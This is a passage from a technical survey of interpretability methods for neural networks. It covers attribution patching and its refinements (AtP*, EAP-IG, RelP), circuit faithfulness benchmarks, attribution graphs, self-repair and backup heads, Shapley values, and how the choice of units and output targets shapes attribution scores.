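Softmax can cause much larger errors. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first token's score minus the second's. On the original prompt, s is 6 and the weight is 0.998, while on the contrast prompt, s is 0 and the weight is 0.5. Replacing the original s with the contrast value lowers the weight by 0.498. But the slope at s = 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.015, about 3% of the true drop. When the original value is patched into the contrast prompt instead, the slope at s = 0 is 0.25 and the predicted rise is 1.5, which is three times the true rise and impossible because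 an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

These errors are common in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared predicted and measured effects for connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27, with predicted effects about twice as large as the measured ones. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) between predicted and measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. For instruction changes involving directions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

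### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank units by predicted effect, then patch the highest-ranked ones to measure their effects exactly. This exposes units with exaggerated scores, but they never patch a unit whose score is far too low. Their improved method, AtP*, therefore targets two causes of missed units.

One problem is the flat part of softmax. For queries and keys, AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the patched value and uses the slope only for the rest of the model. In the example, it would multiply the true drop of 0.498 in the attention weight by the slope of the target with respect to that weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

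The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the slope overstates the decrease by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the results. The pass that blocks the layer responsible for the −9 gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average so that the unit is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

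On the Pythia-12B model, the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement for attention units. The cancellation repair helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. In that case, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons. They evaluated how well the methods ranked units, but not how accurately they predicted the size of each unit's effect.

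### Integrated gradients inside the network

Another fix is to average the slope over the range between the two values instead of taking it at one end. If only that unit changes, this average multiplied by a′ − a exactly equals the effect of the patch. In the softmax example, averaging over five points (s = 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6) raises the predicted drop from 0.015 to 0.35, and using more points brings it closer to the true value of 0.498.

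Moving units one at a time would again require separate runs for each. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, instead blends the input embeddings of the two prompts, so that all units move together. The score of a connection from component u to component v is

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂z_v, summed over m blends of the two prompts,

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the original and contrast prompts, ∂L/∂z_v is the slope with respect to v's input, and L is the target with its sign reversed. Five blends were enough in their experiments. A variant blends the activations of one layer at a time, which makes the cost grow with the number of layers.

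Because all units move together, EAP-IG does not estimate the same quantity as activation patching. If x1 and x2 in the running example move in step from one prompt to the other, integrated gradients predicts drops of 8 and 12, which divide the joint effect between them, whereas patching gives 20 and 18. This difference may help explain EAP-IG's mixed results on GPT-2 small. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching on every task, higher than plain attribution patching, but its errors were not consistently smaller and its ranking of all connections was no better. It agreed more closely with activation patching only on roughly the top 50 connections.

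### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, namely a unit's relevance divided by its activation:

(a′ − a) · ρ, where ρ is the coefficient on the original prompt.

The coefficients also come from a single backward pass, so RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

The rule for normalization shows why this can help. Suppose a token's two activations are 3 and 4 on the original prompt and −3 and −4 on the contrast prompt. Dividing the original activations by their root mean square gives 0.85 and 1.13, and patching reverses both signs. Attribution patching predicts no change, because making both activations slightly smaller leaves the normalized values the same. RelP treats the divisor as a constant. Both prompts have the same divisor here, so RelP predicts the change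 exactly. If the contrast values were 6 and 8, patching would leave the normalized values the same, so attribution patching would be right and RelP wrong. RelP's rule therefore suits patches that change the direction of a layer's activations more than their size.

The half rule for products is also more accurate for some units than for others. If an early unit a supplies both factors of a product, the output is a². Lowering a from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, which the half rule predicts correctly, while the slope predicts a drop of 2. But if we patch only one factor of x1·x2 from 1 to 0 and keep the other at 1, the slope correctly predicts a drop of 1, while the half rule predicts 0.5.

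The table compares the passes needed to score all n units in a model with L layers for one pair of prompts:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | n + 2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| AtP* | equivalent of fewer than 4 | L + 1 |
| EAP-IG, m blends of the inputs | about m + 1 | m |
| Integrated gradients on activations, m steps | about m·L | about m·L |
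| RelP | 2 | 1 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. The contrast sentence swapped the two names, and the target was the margin between them. They compared the two fast methods, attribution patching and RelP, with activation patching in eight models. The units were attention outputs, MLP outputs (MLPs are the blocks of neurons between attention layers), and the residual stream, the running sum of all earlier outputs. Each cell gives the correlations with activation patching, rounded to two decimals, for attribution patching first and then RelP.

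| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
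| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

The gains were largest for MLP outputs, including the rise from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in most models, and RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Although the paper lists a rule that holds attention weights constant, these experiments used ordinary gradients through attention, so RelP would make the same error as attribution patching in the softmax example. RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where they were between 0.55 and 0.62. A high correlation also doesn't mean the scores are the right size, since scores that were all double the actual effects would have a correlation of 1.

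Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The units were either neurons or learned features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model. They kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the activations of all others with their averages. The features that RelP selected preserved the model's behavior about as well as those selected by integrated gradients with 10 steps, and the neurons it selected did somewhat better. About 100 features preserved most of the behavior, whereas about 1,500 neurons preserved only half.

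In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained much smaller sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each neuron's activation inside the MLP instead of the numbers in the MLP's output, and used RelP with attention held constant. About 200 neurons reproduced the behavior almost perfectly. RelP used a tenth as many backward passes as 10-step integrated gradients and performed better in almost every setting, but not for residual stream features.

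### Paying for a few more measurements

Attribution patching uses only the first-order term of the Taylor series. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term, which takes one more backward pass per unit. For x2 in the running example, this term is ½ · 3² · 4 = 18, which reduces the predicted drop from 36 to the correct value of 18. In the softmax example, it raises the prediction only from 0.015 to 0.06, because the curve is nearly flat around s = 6. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide large patches into several steps and apply the correction at each one.

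The errors below are for the five units with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 20% to 8% with one correction and to 4% with five steps. On factual recall in the same model, it fell only from 53% to 49%. In Pythia-410M, one correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

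The second term depends on the whole network after the patched unit. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature that caused the error. The term can also identify unreliable scores. On GPT-2, correcting only the attention heads where the term was large compared with the original estimate gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all heads, with 28% of the computation.

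*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real patches to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, many neurons' errors have the same sign, so the paper's method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of neurons and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. It then uses its remaining patches on the neurons with the highest estimates. With 256 patches for a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, errors were 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely to checking the highest estimates.

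Corrections learned on earlier prompts are riskier. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual recall but increased it by 52% for the name task in one of the two models tested.

### Do accurate scores find the right units?

Researchers often score units in order to find a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce a behavior without the rest. To test a circuit, they run the original prompt but replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the contrast prompt. The faithfulness of circuit C on this test is

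(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the target with only the circuit intact, m(N) the target for the full model, and m(∅) the target with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's target.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, applies this test to circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of its measures is the average distance from 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. The table shows the three cases in which the researchers were able to patch every connection. The Qwen-2.5 model in the table is the version with half a billion parameters.

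| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Activation patching, which the other methods are meant to approximate, did far worse than them on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. In Hanna and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, circuits from activation patching quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8 on the name task, while those from EAP-IG leveled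 off around 0.6. Activation patching had no clear advantage on a task about capitals and countries.

Later work improved the choice of circuit as well as the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and another averaged several methods. Both generally matched or beat the earlier results, although the first team's circuit for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 did worse than plain attribution patching, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark.

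Even perfect predictions of the effect of each single patch would leave joint effects unknown. As with ablation, the separate drops can add up to more than the effect of patching the units together, or to far less. Suppose an attention head reads from three tokens with scores of 4, 4 and 0. The first two carry the same information, which would add 1 to the target if it received all the attention, and the third carries none. Lowering either of the high scores to 0 reduces the target by only about 0.03, because softmax moves most of the lost attention to the other informative token. Lowering both reduces it by 0.32.

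*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. Its method, GIM, changes the gradient of softmax to approximate the effect of lowering several attention scores at once, and it had the best results on MIB's circuit test when it appeared. But Zhang and Wang found that GIM's scores predicted the effects of single patches less accurately than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases. An improvement in finding circuits can therefore come with less accurate predictions of single patches.

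Zhang and Wang's correction could in principle include joint effects by adding a term for every pair of units, but the number of extra calculations would grow with the square of the number of units. If a circuit has already been proposed, patching all its units at once takes far less computation.

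## How do units in different layers act on one another?

A circuit identifies the units behind a behavior but not how they affect each other. To measure these effects, researchers explain the activation of one unit in a later layer, rather than a logit, by scoring how much each earlier unit contributed to that activation. Each score becomes an edge in a graph of the network.

### Influence between adjacent layers

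Bushnaq and colleagues compute these edges with integrated gradients, along a straight line from zero to a layer's actual activations. They call the result an interaction, but it measures the influence of one unit on another, not a joint effect of two units. According to the discussion under Apollo Research's post, they don't use ablation because scoring every pair of units in two layers of width d would take d² forward passes. Integrated gradients takes only about d backward passes for each integration step. For GPT-2 small, whose layers have a width of 768, that is about 590,000 forward passes compared with about 768 backward passes per step.

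For a single input, the scores are complete because they sum to the later unit's activation. But one input can't show which units a network reuses across inputs. If we can rotate a layer's axes, the direction that matters for an input is always the direction of its activations, so each input would get its own unit. The researchers therefore average over a dataset.

Averaging scores across inputs would let positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose unit a contributes 3 to a later unit on one input and −3 on another, while unit b contributes 1 on both. The later unit's activations are 4 and −2. The average scores are 0 for a and 1 for b, which sum to the average activation of 1 but hide a's influence. Bushnaq and colleagues instead take the root mean square, which gives 3 for a and 1 for b. These scores don't satisfy completeness, because they sum to 4 while the root mean square of the activations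 is about 3.2. They also lose their sign, so a reader can't tell whether a unit raises or lowers the next one. Apollo Research acknowledges the loss of completeness but has found no case, with well-chosen units, where an important connection gets a score near zero.

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is a way of choosing the units. It drops directions along which a layer's activations barely vary, then drops those that don't affect the next layer. Finally, it rotates the remaining directions so that, ideally, only a few strong connections are left.

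LIB worked on small models. In an image classifier, it needed fewer connections to preserve accuracy than principal component analysis, which is based only on how activations vary. It also found one direction in each layer that was almost solely responsible for distinguishing animals from vehicles. The direction in the final layer distinguished them nearly as well as the whole model did. When the researchers set the activation in this direction to the average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

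With LIB, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in GPT-2 small while keeping the increase in error within a fairly lenient limit. But they could remove nearly as many with principal component analysis, and LIB's units were no easier to interpret. They conclude that LIB is not yet suitable for large language models, and suspect they were wrong to assume that there are no more features than dimensions.

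### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drop that assumption in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a second network with up to 30 million learned features to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. When these features replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back as extra nodes, so the outputs match the original model's exactly.

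They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of earlier activations, and the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of all direct paths from s to t. The edges into a feature, including those from error nodes, sum exactly to its input. Because the sum is linear, there is no joint effect to divide.

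Joint effects can still arise at a feature's threshold. Suppose a feature is active only when its input exceeds 5, and two earlier features contribute 3 and 4. The input is 7, so the feature is active, but removing either contribution switches it off. The two edges, with weights 3 and 4, look additive even though the feature needs both contributions.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for writing that word's first letter in the right position. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention weights, which the graph treats as fixed.

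Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The total influence of one feature on another, added up over all paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. This total uses the sizes of the edges without their signs, so two paths that cancel in the model still count as a strong influence. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the original model and the frozen one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer. They suspect that the frozen normalization is partly responsible.

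### What freezing removes

Freezing the attention weights leaves out any effect a unit has by changing where a head attends. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text about visiting Aunt Sally and "Aunt" appears again, it predicts "Sally" as the next word. The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why any head attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, the graph mostly shows that "B" came from the letter B in the list of options, not how the model determined that option B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

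Freezing normalization removes a different interaction, in which one unit changes the scale of all the others through the shared divisor. The graphs also leave out inactive features, whether or not anything is frozen. For example, familiar names suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for being unable to answer. That suppression may explain an answer, but a graph of active features doesn't show it.

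### Splitting an attention score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore part of what freezing removes. Before softmax, an attention score is the product of a query vector and a key vector. Each vector is a sum of contributions from features, so the product expands into one term for each pair:

(q1 + q2 + …) · (k1 + k2 + …) = q1·k1 + q1·k2 + q2·k1 + q2·k2 + …

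Constants and reconstruction errors add further terms. With a baseline of zero, the term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature equals that pair's dividend, and larger groups of features have no dividends. The method therefore gives the joint effect of each pair without having to divide it between the two features.

Suppose the name in the example is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the model has just read "Aunt Mary" for the second time. Two pairs of query and key features help direct attention to "Sue". In one, a query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary". In the other, a feature for names of aunts and uncles appears in both the query and the key. The cross terms between the pairs are weak, so the model seems to combine two separate clues.

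Scores for single features can also miss why the model answers similar questions differently. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on features at the word "banana", but the difference is only clear when those features are paired with the color features. "Yellow" and "banana" together raise the scores of one set of attention heads and lower those of another, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

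The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all tokens. A pair of features may matter only because it lowers the score of a competing token, and the method doesn't pick out such pairs automatically. The lists of pairs are also long, since 100 active features on each side make 10,000 pairs for a single score. To keep track of which head carries each edge, Kamath and colleagues had to place features at every layer, so edges through MLPs are no longer linear.

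Two later projects use different units for attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made of Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include separate nodes for attention.

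In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to alter the answer. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that without this freezing, other heads start attending to "Sally" to compensate.

### Backup heads

Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found such compensation in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over from the name movers, the heads that write "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John.

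Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how this distorts single-unit scores on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Inserting one name mover's original activation into the contrast run raised the margin between the names by 2.58, more than for any other head. But overwriting the same head in the original run lowered the margin by only 0.29, because its interaction with the rest of the model was −2.28. Overwriting, the usual test, therefore ranked this head 12th of 144. Four backup heads that ranked between 4th and 12th by insertion ranked between 15th and 128th by overwriting.

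Inserting activations into the contrast run misses other heads. Nine heads help the model detect that "John" appears twice, but they have almost no effect unless later heads use their output. Overwriting ranked all nine in the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit, while inserting ranked only one of them that high.

The effect of a group of heads can also change sign when other heads are ablated. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by about 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so no single score could describe their effect in both cases.

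Heads labeled "backup" relate to the name movers in several ways. Ablating the name movers raised one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a replacement. Another backup head went from hurting the correct answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, the head's effect changed by at most 0.02.

### Self-repair in other models

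Compensation also occurs outside this task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer in a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the effect in ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Repair followed the ablation of many later-layer heads in several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the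 ablation.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that partly offset the removal of a head, one of which is normalization. Removing a head's output usually makes the final activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the divisor shrinks enough to scale everything up by 2%. The logit becomes 14.5 · 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. They estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this number only a rough guide.

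The other mechanism involves neurons that partly erase what earlier units write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

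### Compensation without a reaction

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units oppose certain earlier units all the time, rather than reacting to damage. In their view, an ablation makes this opposition visible by removing the units being opposed.

They tested this on pairs of true and false statements that four language models had to classify. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons with a dose λ, where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured the contribution E of each later unit r:

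E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

Here own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ_r is the strength of the connection. A negative γ_r indicates a counterweight, which opposes the core neurons' signal. A permanent counterweight gives a straight sloping line, whereas a unit that switched on only after damage would give a flat line followed by a rise.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

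This is good evidence against a sudden switch for most of the units tested, but weaker evidence for a general rule, because the main experiment used one task and units chosen for their association with words such as "true" and "false". Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest. But the two studies measured different things, and swapping in the activation from an opposite statement does not necessarily shrink the final activations as removing a head does.

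The dose also shows why an ablation can be stronger than intended. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Activations of 5, 4 and 3 correspond to doses of 1, 0 and −1, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4. This does far more than remove the difference between true and false, and it falls outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines.

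### AND, OR and additive gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the edges of a circuit by patching in both directions. Overwriting can miss the inputs of an OR gate, and inserting can miss those of an AND gate. They therefore label an edge AND if only overwriting finds it, OR if only inserting finds it, and additive if both do.

In a basic check on GPT-2 small, the gate labels matched the effects of removing inputs. Removing one input of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one input of an OR gate did little. For additive gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. In the name task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged the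 model's performance more than removing one of the same size found by overwriting alone.

However, the labels depend on how large an effect must be to count. If x1 and x2 in the running example are internal units, overwriting them lowers the target by 20 and 18 respectively, and inserting them raises it by 2 and 0. With a threshold of 1, x1 is additive and x2 belongs to an AND gate, but with a threshold of 5, both belong to an AND gate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method, so they don't measure how common backups are in the model itself.

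### Neuron Shapley

Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2020, averages a neuron's effect over many subsets of the other neurons rather than relying on either direction of patching. Two units that duplicate each other therefore share the credit instead of both scoring 0.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to Inception-v3, an image classifier with about 17,000 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. Removing only the 30 filters with the highest scores effectively destroyed the model's accuracy. Computing the scores is slow, because switching the filters off one by one in a single random order takes about 17,000 evaluations, each on a set of images. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the number of evaluations by concentrating them on filters that might still be among the most important.

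Shapley values don't distinguish between a unit that is working and one that could take over. If a backup unit stays inactive until the primary unit fails, each gets half the credit, although the primary unit produces the entire effect in the intact model.

When one unit activates another, the credit each gets depends on what it means for a unit to be "present". Suppose unit a activates unit b, and only b acts directly on the output, which is 1. If a present unit computes its activation from the input it receives, the output requires both units, so each gets 1/2. If a present unit instead has its original activation restored, b produces the output without a, so b gets 1 and a gets 0.

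### Neurons or learned features

The choice of units can create or remove interactions. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and the output is the square of their average. With a baseline of 0, each neuron has an individual effect of 1/4, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 1/2. If we treat the average as a single learned feature, it has an individual effect of 1 and there is no interaction.

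Ameisen and colleagues prefer learned features to neurons because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. In their comparisons, learned features scored higher on interpretability, and graphs built from them captured more of the model's computation. Letting each feature write to many layers also shortens the paths through the graph. In an example about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each feature could write to only one layer.

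But a shorter graph can hide interactions. With single-layer features, the graph for the same example showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. Features that write to many layers merged this chain and hid the reinforcement. Learned features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. An analyst who ablates one such feature may underestimate the concept's importance because related features remain.

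In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers should return to the network's own neurons. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and to neurons that expand from one concept into related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

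Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, a neuron with a clear meaning can still interact strongly with others, as many of Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights do. Neurons are part of the model itself, which is an advantage when measuring interactions. With learned features, an analyst must also check that an interaction exists in the original model and not only in the network trained to imitate it.

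## Which output of a classifier should be explained?

The choice of target can create or remove joint effects, just as the choice of units can. If z_c is the logit of class c, softmax gives that class the probability

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), summed over all classes k.

The probabilities sum to 1, and each one depends on all the logits. To explain why a model predicted class a, an analyst can choose among several targets:

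| Target | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_a | What raised the raw score of a? |
| Margin | z_a − z_b | Why a rather than b? |
| Probability | p_a | What made the model this confident in a? |
| Log-probability | ln p_a | By what factor did each unit change the probability of a? |
| Log-odds | ln(p_a / (1 − p_a)) | Why a rather than any other class? |

With only two classes, the log-odds equal the margin.

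Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) argue in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, based on social science research, that people who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. They call the model's actual output the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose a model reads a biography and classifies its subject as a dentist. A mention of a medical center may explain why it chose dentist rather than accountant, but probably not why it chose dentist rather than surgeon.

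They also measured how much the foil matters. Their model judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They removed from its internal representation the information about whether the second sentence reuses the words of the first. When the model had answered "follows", the probability of that answer fell by 0.433 as a share of the combined probability of "follows" and "neutral", but by only 0.006 as a share of the combined probability of "follows" and "contradicts".

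### A joint effect that two classes share

Let the running example, x1 + x1·x2², be the logit of class a, and let x1·x2² be the logit of class b. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the logits are 20 and 18. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients attributes 8 to x1 and 12 to x2 for logit a, and 6 and 12 for logit b. For the margin, logit a minus logit b, it attributes 2 to x1 and 0 to x2, because the joint effect of 18 is in both logits and cancels.

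Explaining logit a therefore makes x2 look like the main reason for the prediction. But if a and b are the only classes, x2 has no effect on either probability. The probability of a is 0.88 whether x2 is 0 or 3.

The answer changes if there is a third class, c, whose logit is always 10. The margin between a and c is x1 + x1·x2² − 10, so its scores are again 8 and 12. Although x2 does not explain why the model ranked a above b, the model would have chosen c without x2.

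### The scale can create joint effects

Suppose a two-class model has the margin x1 + x2, and both units are 2. The units act separately, so the margin has no interaction. The probability is 0.5 with neither unit, 0.881 with one and 0.982 with both, so the pair's dividend is

0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28.

For the log-probability the dividend is −0.46. It is negative because the probability can rise only a little further, not because the two units duplicate each other, as a negative dividend usually suggests. If the margin is x1 + x2 − 4 instead, the dividend for the probability is +0.28, and the same two units seem to depend on each other. An analyst who finds an interaction in a probability should therefore check whether it also appears in the margin.

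The probability can still be the right output to explain. If a hospital sends every case with a probability below 0.8 to a doctor, either unit alone is enough to avoid a referral, so the second is redundant for that purpose.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared explanations of log-odds and probabilities for language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. These models are often very confident, so when two cues support the same answer, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. On inputs with planted rules, using log-odds recovered OR interactions more reliably when the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but recovered AND interactions less reliably. On ordinary text, Shapley values for log-odds had no consistent advantage over those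 for probabilities.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount g to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(g), which cancels:

exp(z_c + g) / Σ exp(z_k + g) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that g can be any function of the input, not just a constant. The gradient of every logit then changes by the gradient of g, while the probabilities stay the same for every input. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

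In the running example, adding 10·x2 to every logit raises x2's integrated gradients score for logit a from 12 to 42. Subtracting x1·x2² from every logit instead lowers the scores of x1 and x2 for logit a from 8 and 12 to 2 and 0. The scores for the margin between a and b are 2 and 0 in the original and both modified versions.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem with Grad-CAM heatmaps. In the image classifier VGG19, they added up the activations at the upper left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The model's probabilities and the heatmaps for them did not change, but the heatmaps for single logits now highlighted the upper left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

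Further training would not remove the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could use this trick to discredit a model in a public repository, and that users would struggle to notice it. They show only a few images, but the probabilities and their heatmaps provably stay the same for every image.

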